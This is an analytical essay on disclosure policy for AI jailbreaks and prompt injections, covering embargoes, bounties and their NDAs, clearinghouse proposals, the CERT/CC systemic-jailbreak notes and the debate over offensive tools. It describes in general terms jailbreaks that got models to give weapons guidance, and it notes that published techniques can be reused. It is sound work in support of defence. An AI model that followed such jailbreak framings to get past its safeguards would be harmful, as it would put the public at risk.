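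A dispute over Cursor, an AI code editor, shows that publishing a flaw can prompt a vendor to respond publicly. In December 2025, the security firm Mindgard reported a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. It was an ordinary software bug with no prompt involved. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* reports that the firm published after more than six months without a patch or any public acknowledgement. Cursor then gave the press a detailed response and conceded that it should have told Mindgard its decision directly, but it did not accept responsibility for fixing the flaw. According to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*, Cursor argued that the attack fell outside the bounty programme because it needed malicious material already in the user's project.

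## The case for reporting first and publishing later

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, assume that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about one. Bargury believes the opposite about prompt injections, and much of the disagreement over publishing follows from that difference. If a developer can block an attack within days or weeks, posting the prompt early lets bad actors copy it and collect dangerous information until the block arrives. The people this information might harm gain nothing from seeing the prompt, because they have no model to protect.

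Researchers have already followed the software procedure for at least one attack on a language model. Cattell and colleagues cite a team that found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data. The team told OpenAI privately and published after the standard 90 days.

Most people who find a jailbreak have a harder time. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, and Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Both would benefit from better treatment of people who report flaws, but they also know the existing reporting channels first-hand. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated response.

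Other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, or accept the most dangerous ones only from people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect some researchers who face these restrictions to publish anyway, for attention, in retaliation or to force a fix. Others might sell what they have found. Better reporting channels should therefore mean fewer working jailbreak prompts on social media.

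The two also suggest that developers may not acknowledge a report for legal reasons, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone who sues them for negligence. This is plausible, but the two have no direct evidence that it explains any particular unanswered email.

Their evidence of danger is also indirect. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attack planning. These reports suggest that violent groups want jailbreaks, but they don't suggest that the groups get them from published research.

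### Four changes and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. The first is to narrow the NDAs. Researchers would still have to keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a set period had passed. The NDA would also let them warn governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness.

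Developers would also publish their rubric for grading how severe a jailbreak is, in enough detail for a biologist or security specialist to apply it. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in its published statistics.

The other two changes are more routine. Programmes would run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to test one product. Developers would also regularly share jailbreaks and defences with each other, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data.

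In the medium term, the two propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade the reports against a rubric written with input from all the leading developers, and ask outside specialists whether a model's answers were dangerous. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish with credit and pay them a developer-funded bounty. It would also publish how often jailbreaks succeeded against each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

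The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC but would release less than Project Zero does. Under the NDA terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend, the researcher eventually publishes a general description, and the prompt might stay secret permanently. That should reassure people who worry about attackers, but the description would be of little use to a lecturer who wants students to study a real example.

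It also weakens the deadline. Software vendors hurry because missing a deadline publicly exposes their customers to risk. A developer that ignored the clearinghouse would face only a one-paragraph description and a poor figure in a table of repair times. The table might embarrass developers enough to make them hurry, particularly if business customers or regulators read it, but nobody has tried publishing one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also leave open how long the embargo should last and what the clearinghouse should do about a developer that refuses to fix anything.

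### What counts as a flaw, and who decides

Two earlier proposals cover much more than jailbreaks. Cattell and colleagues published the first, coordinated flaw disclosure, in 2024. Longpre and Appel wrote the second with 32 others from AI, security, law and social science. The two summarised it in March 2025 in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope of a model's design. They would require each vendor to state both in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it is known to fail. Suppose a prompt gets a model to write a convincing phishing email. This counts as a flaw if the model is a public assistant and the vendor promises in the card that it refuses such requests, but not if the vendor released a raw model without protections for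 other companies to build on and made that clear in the card.

This suits a field in which models have very different purposes, but a vendor could avoid reports about jailbreaks by promising nothing in its card. Cattell and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a clause that brings a use within scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the vendor intended. They leave the threshold open.

The vendor first checks whether the researcher's examples show what the report claims, then whether the behaviour violates the model card. If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which can look at confidential data that the vendor won't show the researcher. Cattell and colleagues think this right to appeal matters more for models than for ordinary software because a vendor can reject a report on statistical grounds that nobody outside can check. They also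 want the examples kept and rerun on later versions, since a flaw that disappears from one version of a model may return in the next.

Longpre and Appel start with the report form, where a researcher would record the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and which policies it violates. For bad outputs, the researcher should also say how often they appear. A screenshot doesn't show whether a jailbreak works every time or once in 200 attempts, and the two call for different responses.

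Their proposed AI Disclosure Coordination Center would route these reports to everyone who could help, from data suppliers and developers to app makers and government agencies, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the disclosure period and handle requests for extensions. A later paper with many of the same authors defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Including implicit policies means that a developer can't avoid flaw reports by leaving its model card empty, but people may disagree about what its unwritten policy is. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concede in *FLARE-AI* that deciding what is reportable means choosing what behaviour is acceptable.

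Barton-Cooper and Gleave avoid most of that argument by dealing only with jailbreaks, where the developer has already decided what the model should refuse. They still need someone to judge how severe each jailbreak is, and they don't want the developer to do it. Cattell and colleagues would involve outsiders only on appeal, and expect few appeals. If most developers are honest but busy, outside review on appeal is probably enough. But if developers routinely play down reports that would embarrass them, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect, many researchers would need to appeal, and some would give up before they did.

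The proposals also conflict over anonymity. Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report without giving their names, while the clearinghouse would check everyone's identity. An identity check makes it easier to pay people and exclude criminals, but a researcher who fears legal action from the developer may prefer to stay anonymous.

### A promise not to sue

A researcher who reports a jailbreak to a developer also gives the developer proof that the researcher broke its terms of use. Longpre and Appel warn that broad terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can put people off looking for flaws at all. They want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that the researchers broke published rules for testing. Their paper includes legal wording that developers can adopt.

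Software companies have offered promises of safe harbour for years, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that these clearly cover jailbreaks, which developers often exclude from the security programmes that offer such protection. A safe harbour for this work would also have to protect the researcher's account, because a hobbyist is much more likely to lose access to a chatbot than to be sued, and can't continue the research without it.

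Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tries one prompt on eight companies' chatbots needs eight promises. None of them binds a prosecutor. Longpre and colleagues raise the hardest case, sexual abuse images of children, where possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Few of the reporting systems they examined warn researchers about this.

### One jailbreak, several developers

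A prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often gets past another's, probably because developers train on similar text with similar methods. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) described two jailbreaks that worked on several services with almost the same wording. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven.

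Suppose the finder of such a prompt tells only OpenAI. OpenAI blocks the prompt, and the finder publishes it after the agreed period. This is standard coordinated disclosure for OpenAI's users, but it is full disclosure without warning for users of the other seven services, whose developers may learn of the jailbreak at the same time as attackers. The finder could avoid this by never publishing, but then the other models would stay vulnerable, and someone less scrupulous could try the prompt on them.

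Telling all eight developers gives each a chance to fix the problem, but each could also leak the prompt. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it during the embargo (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 8 per cent with eight recipients and 11 per cent with twelve. Some recipients will be worse at keeping secrets than others. Each also learns that its competitors' products have an embarrassing weakness, which its sales team might use against them.

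Project Zero's rule of telling only the party that must write the fix doesn't help here, because each AI developer has to fix its own model. A clearinghouse could still narrow the circle by trying the prompt on each model first and contacting only the developers whose models fail. (Trying it on a hosted model already sends the text to that developer's servers, though nobody there may notice.)

The developers will also finish their fixes at different times. Ending the embargo when the first fix is ready exposes the other models, while waiting for every developer lets the slowest one decide when the public hears. Copies of a model that people have downloaded to their own machines may never get the fix. Somebody has to pick a date and accept that some models will still be vulnerable, which is easier for an organization that doesn't sell any of them.

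CERT/CC reported the jailbreaks to five companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 6 March 2025, to Meta on 18 March, and to X, whose chatbot is Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, 50 days after its first notices but only 17 days after the one to X. It described each jailbreak in a few sentences and left out the prompts.

CERT/CC's note doesn't make clear how the companies responded or which chatbots were safe on the day of publication. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but six of the seven companies on its notification list had sent no statement and had the status "unknown". DeepSeek replied that it considered this a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC recorded it as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same note names it among the affected services. CERT/CC can't make a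 company answer, and neither could the proposed clearinghouse unless developers signed up to its terms.

### Where a researcher can report now

CERT/CC had handled at least one jailbreak before this. In January 2025, its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) described an attack on a single company's model, also in general terms. These notes show that an established software body can take jailbreak reports under its ordinary procedure, at least when the jailbreak isn't very dangerous. CERT/CC rated the two systemic jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but considered the risk higher because they worked so widely.

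Many AI researchers have never heard of CERT/CC, and those who have may not know which other forms to fill in. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the number of fields ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 at MITRE's database of attacks on AI. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to send each organisation a separate report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that this could take a day or more of form-filling for a flaw that affects a dozen organisations.

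Their answer is FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026. The researcher first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the researcher to the proper authorities and does not take a report. Otherwise it asks for up to 30 pieces of information, six of them required, and suggests which developers, databases and security bodies should receive the report. The researcher can send the report to any of them or download it.

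One of the recipients is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a report sent this way enters VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses for software flaws. Staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI security team review the report and, if they think it is worth pursuing, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a note. The jailbreak is then handled much like the bug in the photo viewer.

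FLARE-AI is the closest thing yet to a clearinghouse's intake system, but it doesn't grade reports, pay bounties or set embargoes. On release it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts while designing it and watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws, but they have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI has no such collection because it doesn't store reports centrally, but a full clearinghouse would need to store them to manage embargoes.

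Anthropic runs the most open of the developers' own reporting channels, which accepts cybersecurity jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, and Anthropic started it after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. Anthropic still requires secrecy for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

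Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, and the timing supports them. But it is also reasonable to treat the two fields differently, because a model's advice on breaking into a computer loses much of its value once the vendor patches the computer, while no patch can protect people from a nerve agent. That justifies keeping prompts and outputs secret for longer, but it isn't a reason to avoid warning a second developer.

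Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs 0DIN, a bounty programme that acts as a broker between people who find flaws in AI models and the models' developers. It accepts flaws in many companies' models and, according to its *Program Scope*, offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its internal parameters. The summaries in its *Public Disclosures* give a severity rating, a score and a sentence or two on how the attack is framed, but not the full prompt. Defenders can learn from them what sort of conversation to look for, though a practised jailbreaker could probably write a working version of the attack from some of the summaries.

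Developers can also warn each other directly. Anthropic said in an undated statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that it was piloting a process with other developers for disclosing significant risks and their remedies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has since brokered an agreement to share such information. This could solve much of the transfer problem among members without extra paperwork for the researcher. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask members to publish how much they use the agreement, and developers outside the forum get no warning through it.

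### Whether an embargo still buys time

The main objection to embargoes is that AI tools help attackers find the same flaws sooner. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to give up embargoes for flaws found with language models. In his post to the oss-security mailing list, he also worried that AI companies train on their customers' conversations, so a model that one person used to study a secret bug might help someone else find it.

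Greg Dahlman replied that training takes far longer than the embargoes on that list, which last at most 14 days. He also thought Stanley was treating all AI-assisted discoveries alike. Anyone could probably find a bug that a small free model found on a desktop computer, but perhaps not one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. Publishing at once also doesn't give maintainers more time to work. In his view, models have sped up finding bugs much more than fixing them, so a stream of public emergencies would interrupt maintainers and slow repairs further. He would reserve immediate publication for real emergencies.

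Stanley and Dahlman were discussing ordinary software, but Dahlman's point about cost also applies well to jailbreaks. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. For those two models, keeping any one jailbreak secret protects very little, because an attacker can find another in the same way. Secrecy protects more when a jailbreak took specialists months to develop. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this by giving a technique a higher discoverability score if it is public or easy to find, and no score if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

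How long the fix takes matters just as much. Suppose attackers have a 10 per cent chance each day of finding a particular jailbreak, a deliberately pessimistic figure. The chance that they still haven't found it after 30 days is about 4 per cent, so a month's embargo would achieve almost nothing. After seven days the chance is still about 48 per cent. A company that hosts its own model and can block the jailbreak within a week therefore benefits from a short embargo even at this rate. Eight companies that wait for the slowest to finish its fix benefit much less, which is a good reason to give them one short deadline from the start.

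Rediscovery is also less damaging than publication. An attacker who finds a prompt may keep it private or sell it to a few others, while a prompt posted on social media reaches people who would never have looked for one. A high rate of rediscovery is therefore a stronger reason to shorten embargoes than to abolish them. Project Zero and Anthropic both drew that conclusion for software when they shortened their deadlines.

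Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't estimate how often two people find the same jailbreak independently. Public evidence is weak at best. One of 0DIN's summaries describes a trick very like the second of CERT/CC's systemic jailbreaks, but the same person may have reported both. A clearinghouse that received most reports could count duplicates and adjust its embargoes accordingly, although its count would miss jailbreaks found by attackers who never report them.

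## The case for withholding tools and details

An embargo only delays publication, but some researchers and developers think certain material should stay private permanently, or go only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. They argue this most often about jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons. Security practitioners had already made a similar case against free tools for breaking into computers.

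### A leak that a fix can't undo

Blocking a jailbreak prevents people from using it to get new answers, but anyone who has already saved instructions for making a chemical weapon still has them and can pass them on to people who never used the model.

The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people see the prompt. If one reader in 10,000 would try to misuse it (an invented figure) and 20,000 people see it before the fix, the chance that at least one of them would try is about 86 per cent. If only ten of the developer's staff see it, the chance is about 0.1 per cent, even if they are no more trustworthy than the public. The chance of an actual attack is much smaller, because the reader would also need skill, materials and answers that a library doesn't offer. But a successful attack with a contagious disease could kill people far away who had no say in whether the researcher published.

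Help with a cyberattack goes out of date sooner, though an attack on a hospital could do its damage before anyone installs a patch.

This argument supports permanent secrecy for the model's answers more strongly than for the prompt. Few people who defend a model need the full instructions for a weapon, except the specialists who judge how dangerous the instructions are and the engineers who train classifiers to block them. Other developers do need the prompt because it may work on their models too, which also means it can remain dangerous after the first developer has fixed its own model.

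### Bounties that require silence

OpenAI and Anthropic both run private bounties for biological jailbreaks. Researchers apply to Anthropic's programme through a form and, if accepted, sign an NDA. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biological questions and free access to its latest model with the current classifiers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic grades the answers at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric.

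Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose almost anything else, including the questions, how the classifiers work, who else takes part, and any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may indefinitely share or publish whatever participants submit.

OpenAI first ran its bounty programme in rounds. *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got a model to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a fresh chat. *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required that the attempt not trigger moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) reduced the test to five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI chooses the participants and requires them to sign an NDA, which in the earlier rounds covered "all prompts,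 completions, findings, and communications".

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The questions show what a developer's specialists most want to keep from attackers, and details of a classifier could help someone bypass it. The money also gives a researcher a reason to go to the developer instead of the black market, a benefit Anthropic has pointed out, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

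### What the NDAs leave out

The NDAs keep a flaw secret even after the developer has fixed it. An old prompt may still work on another company's model, or on a later version of the developer's own. That is a good reason to keep the prompt private, but not to stop the finder from saying that the developer took five months to fix the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs reduce a serious risk, but they think the current ones protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public.

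They also find it unclear whether a participant may warn anyone else. A researcher who breaks OpenAI's model and then finds that the same prompt works on Google's might breach the NDA by telling Google. The agreements don't clearly allow warning a government either, so the two propose exceptions for both kinds of warning. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other, but the researcher can't check whether they did.

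Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, raised a narrower objection in Luta Security's *Bug Bounty Evolution*, a 2022 piece on software bounties. She complained that researchers sign away their right to speak without any guarantee of pay. A company can confirm that a bug is real and still pay nothing because someone else reported it first. She doesn't object to NDAs for penetration testers, whose contracts guarantee their fee.

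Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her to criticize AI developers' NDAs, and her complaint applies, because someone could spend weeks on a biological jailbreak, earn nothing and still have to keep quiet. But OpenAI or Anthropic could resolve her complaint by paying every participant for their time, without telling the public anything more about the jailbreaks.

Moussouris has also accused some companies of using private bounties to bury reports. She told TechTarget that they trick a hacker into signing an NDA for a programme with no other members, which lets them leave the flaw unfixed. She wasn't speaking about AI developers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of this.

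Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, thinks non-disclosure terms break the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, in which researchers accepted silence because it was temporary. In an August 2025 talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, Albert called on companies and bounty platforms to ban such terms and advised researchers on when the terms are unenforceable. Schneier, in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, connected the talk to his 2007 point that responsible disclosure works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

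The threat to publish was never very credible for biological jailbreaks, because a conscientious researcher wouldn't post a prompt that helps people make weapons, however slowly the developer responded. An NDA therefore takes less bargaining power from the researcher than it does in software, but it still removes some of the little outside pressure the developer was under.

Researchers who dislike the terms can publish on social media instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers choose to post on X. They also found that comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News were mostly critical. One user interested in the work wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many capable people stayed away from the bounty, or what they did with their jailbreaks.

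Better evidence about researchers' motives comes from software. Lawfare, a law and policy site, cites a survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in which 92 per cent of researchers had taken part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Those who went public instead often did so after communication with the vendor broke down. If jailbreakers are similar, answering their emails might prevent more leaks than tightening NDAs would. But some jailbreakers post for attention or fun, and a developer could reasonably refuse to give those people its list of biological questions.

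### The dispute over offensive tools

In 2019 and 2020, security practitioners argued about what they called offensive security tools. One was Empire, a free program for controlling Windows computers after a break-in. The people updating it predicted that criminals and state-backed hackers would keep using it. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer at the security company Mandiant, asked on Twitter why, given that prediction, they were improving it.

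Andrew Thompson, also of Mandiant, wrote a blog post that caused much of the argument. In *Comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, Miessler quotes him as accepting that such tools can be useful for security but objecting to their release on the public internet.

Bejtlich argued in *Security community tools help intruders* that public attack tools undermine defenders' efforts to make break-ins harder. Attackers used to have to write their own software, but penetration testers now write it and give it away. Public tools also make attackers harder to identify, because a program points to a particular group only if no one else uses it. He also worried about researchers publishing copies of the most skilled groups' methods. Those groups are few and attack a limited number of targets, but any petty criminal can use a published copy against everyone else.

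The tool's author suffers almost none of this harm. A popular release can bring a tester reputation and clients, while a company hit by ransomware pays for the break-in. Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, warned that ego and self-interest can distort a researcher's judgment, and asked researchers to give their own benefit no more weight than anyone else's. He found this hard to do himself. He had published the mistakes in a piece of ransomware, which helped victims recover their files but also showed the ransomware's author what to correct. Years later, he still wasn't sure he had been right to publish them.

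When volunteers keep adding features to a tool, it stays useful to attackers for longer, because defenders learn to recognise a program that no longer changes. *AdaptixC2* (Underhill, 2025) describes a case in which criminals used a free framework for penetration testers in ransomware attacks around the world.

The usual answer is that attackers would otherwise write their own tools. Amit Serper, replying to Bejtlich, added that defenders wouldn't know those tools, whereas they can study Empire. The blogger daniel-infosec, in *Adding to the Dialogue*, considered this the best objection but thought it conceded the main point. Attackers have limited money and time, so writing tools leaves them less for break-ins. He also doubted that most organisations could turn a newly published tool into a working defence.

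Bejtlich went further in a comment on the newsletter Venture in Security, saying that offensive tools benefit only a "security one percent". Miessler's article cites a 2018 Gartner study in which 35 per cent of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer had no cybersecurity staff.

The blog post *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply to Thompson, argued instead that restricting tools handicaps the weakest defenders. Both sides are partly right, because they have different organisations in mind. A company with no security staff won't test itself with Empire, so releasing the tool exposes it to attacks without helping it prepare for them. But if a company has one overworked engineer, that engineer might use a free tool and be unable to afford a commercial one.

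The same post also doubted that restrictions work. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool, check their buyers, yet by the post's account most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet run pirated copies. Even the US National Security Agency lost its hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers, who put them online. The post treats that leak as a net gain for security because vendors fixed flaws and alert organisations could prepare. But criminals used one of the leaked exploits in WannaCry, a huge ransomware outbreak in 2017 that harmed organisations that hadn't patched. The leak therefore supports Bejtlich's fear about powerful tools reaching everyone at least as well as it supports open release.

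Miessler favoured releasing more tools wherever defenders could learn from them, but was willing to discuss controls on any tool so strong that learning would not help them. His rule supports releasing prompt injection tools if testing helps developers improve their partial defences. Otherwise, it supports restricting them, even though he later compared injections to Metasploit's modules.

The argument that releasing a tool saves attackers development work is strongest where a jailbreak takes specialists months to find, as it may when classifiers screen questions about biology. A program that automated the search would spare an attacker those months of work.

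Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's simulated attacks on clients, has since added a reason for secrecy that hardly existed in 2019. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he argues that models learn from published techniques and help unskilled people use them. Readers once had to set up a lab and practise, which gave defenders time to prepare. He gives no measurements. A model that can search the web may also be able to explain a new technique without being trained on it, in which case keeping a post out of training data would achieve little unless the author also kept it off the open web.

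### Sharing with some people

Fussell already sees speakers describing techniques without releasing all their code, and developers giving new tools only to testers they know. He expects the most advanced work to move into private groups. Beginners would find it harder to enter the field, and vendors that built their defences from public research would have to pay for private partnerships.

A researcher with a new jailbreak has similar options. The simplest is to black out the prompt in the paper, which avoids having to decide which readers to trust. But the rest of the paper can still reveal how the jailbreak works, and other researchers can't repeat the test without the prompt.

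Access on request solves the second problem. The researcher keeps the prompts private and sends them only to people who explain who they are and why they need them. daniel-infosec suggested something similar for offensive tools, comparing them to prescription medicines. He admitted that this was gatekeeping and defended it as a way to keep standards up.

But chatbot testing, unlike medicine, has no licensing bodies, so a researcher would have to judge each request alone and would probably trust a university address more than a talented hobbyist's. Any recipient could also pass the prompt on by pasting it into a message, without having to break a licence key as Cobalt Strike's pirates did.

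Researchers can also publish only a description at first and release the code later, which works until someone else writes the code. According to the notes for the podcast episode *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), the security firm TrustedSec released its exploit for a serious Citrix flaw after another group had published one. By then, withholding it would have protected very few people.

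Bejtlich didn't expect testers to keep their tools private and saw no point in asking them to. Instead, he asked them to publish each new tool with ways to detect and block it.

### Hiding the prompt and hiding the flaw

A paper that redacts the prompt still reveals that the model has a flaw, while the biological bounties keep both the prompt and the flaw secret. The danger of a leak is a strong reason to hide the prompt but a much weaker reason to hide the flaw's existence, because an attacker who learns only that a jailbreak exists still has to find it. Customers, regulators and other developers can use the knowledge that a flaw exists without seeing the prompt.

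Caudill asks researchers to consider whether they can protect users without giving attackers full details, and whether holding back a tool would create a false sense of security or delay a patch. A short public notice that omits the attack prompt often addresses both concerns.

Software companies can use confidentiality terms to hide the existence of a flaw. The blogger mjg59 discussed a bug in the video-calling program Zoom that the company apparently did not intend to fix. If the finder had signed an NDA, the public would presumably never have heard of it. Schneier's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* quotes the finder, Jonathan Leitschuh, complaining that bounty platforms don't hold companies to a 90-day deadline. In The Stack's *When irresponsible disclosure becomes the only responsible option*, another researcher says a bounty's terms prevented them from sharing a flaw,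 even though the vendor's team had been professional and respectful.

Researchers sometimes also hide the abuse of a tool from its developer. Criminals had been using Shellter, a program made for security testers, to spread software that steals personal data. Tom's Hardware's *Popular industry security tool repurposed by cybercriminals to deploy infostealer malware* reports that Shellter's developer accused Elastic Security Labs of withholding this information so that it could publish a surprise exposé. If that account is right, the developer could not respond while the abuse continued because Elastic had not told it.

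A notice that describes the style of conversation that jailbroke a model gives attackers a useful starting point, but one that names only the model, the type of harm and the date of the report helps them very little. A notice of a biological jailbreak, modelled on Project Zero's early notices of software flaws, would put some pressure on a slow developer without helping anyone build a weapon. Under Anthropic's current terms, a participant would need the company's permission to publish it.

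## The case that jailbreaks are not security vulnerabilities

The secret bounties cover only a few kinds of jailbreak. Most others never enter a disclosure process, because many developers regard a jailbreak as unwanted behaviour by the product, not as a security vulnerability. They ask people to report it through a feedback form or a safety email address, along with complaints about false or offensive answers. Publication deadlines, embargoes and credit for the finder are part of the process for vulnerabilities, so they don't normally apply to these reports.

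### An attack on one's own session

In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded jailbreaks used to generate bad content "in your own session", meaning the user's own conversation with the product. A pupil who tricks a homework chatbot into giving the answer hasn't read anyone else's messages or changed anyone else's account. Security teams usually look for data that an attacker has exposed, altered or made unavailable, and the pupil has done none of these things to another customer's data.

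Microsoft's bounty for AI products makes the same distinction and doesn't normally pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. xAI also excludes "self-exploitation" from its bounty for ordinary software bugs, so developers didn't invent this rule to excuse flaws in AI.

Piao and colleagues compare chatbots with spell-checkers. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive message, and by the same reasoning the person who sends a phishing email is responsible for it, even if a chatbot wrote it. But unlike the makers of spell-checkers, chatbot developers train their models to refuse some requests and present this as a safeguard, so a jailbreaker has defeated something the developer built on purpose.

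Many jailbreaks also give the user nothing new. Google (2023) excluded answers to harmful questions if the answers were already online. OpenAI (2026) lists rude language and easily searchable information among the jailbreak results it won't pay for. A chatbot that swears doesn't need an engineer's urgent attention. But these examples don't justify excluding a jailbreak that gives the user help with weapons they couldn't get from a search engine.

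### Bugs that come and go

Google gave more practical reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of its first year of paying people to report flaws in generative AI. The company received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a video. The same prompt may get a different reply from a closely related model, or from the same model on the next attempt. Staff then can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens about once in a hundred attempts.

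That is a serious problem for the staff but a smaller one for an attacker, who can keep trying. If a jailbreak works once in 100 attempts, an attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300, assuming that the attempts are independent and the developer doesn't suspend the account. The same is true of injections. OpenAI accepts reports of injections that hijack another person's agent only if they work at least half the time. An injection that worked one time in ten wouldn't qualify, but an attacker who sent it to 20 people would have an 88 per cent chance of hijacking at least one agent.

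Duplicate reports are another problem, because Google rewards only the first person to report a bug. If one person gets forbidden text by asking for a play and another by asking for a film script, someone has to decide whether the second report is new. Google also suspects that each model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, in which case "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible". OpenAI similarly excludes model safety issues from its security bounty because they aren't separate bugs that it can fix directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

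But the lack of a single patch can't fully explain Google's exclusion. Its rules state that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" and need protections against large-scale misuse. Google pays up to $13,337 for reports of such risks. A technique for changing a business's rating on Google Maps with undetected fake reviews qualifies, while a report that one particular business has fake ratings doesn't. Google could treat jailbreaks in the same way, paying for a new technique but not for every prompt that uses it. The important difference seems to be that the Maps technique deceives other people who use the product. (Piao and colleagues took the title of their study from that sentence and cite it as a reason vendors give for excluding content problems. In Google's rules, it describes problems that the company pays people to report.)

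In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It still excluded jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes that cover jailbreaks for particular harms. OpenAI's exclusion therefore doesn't rest entirely on that definition.

### What 264 vendors tell researchers

Piao, Li and Woods examined how common such exclusions are. They compiled a list of 264 vendors from lists of AI products in nine categories by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in security.txt files (a standard place for websites to put security contacts), on bounty platforms, on the vendor's own site and through web searches. They found that 96 vendors (36 per cent) had no reporting channel, and they collected 168 documents from the rest. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18 per cent) mentioned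 AI risks.

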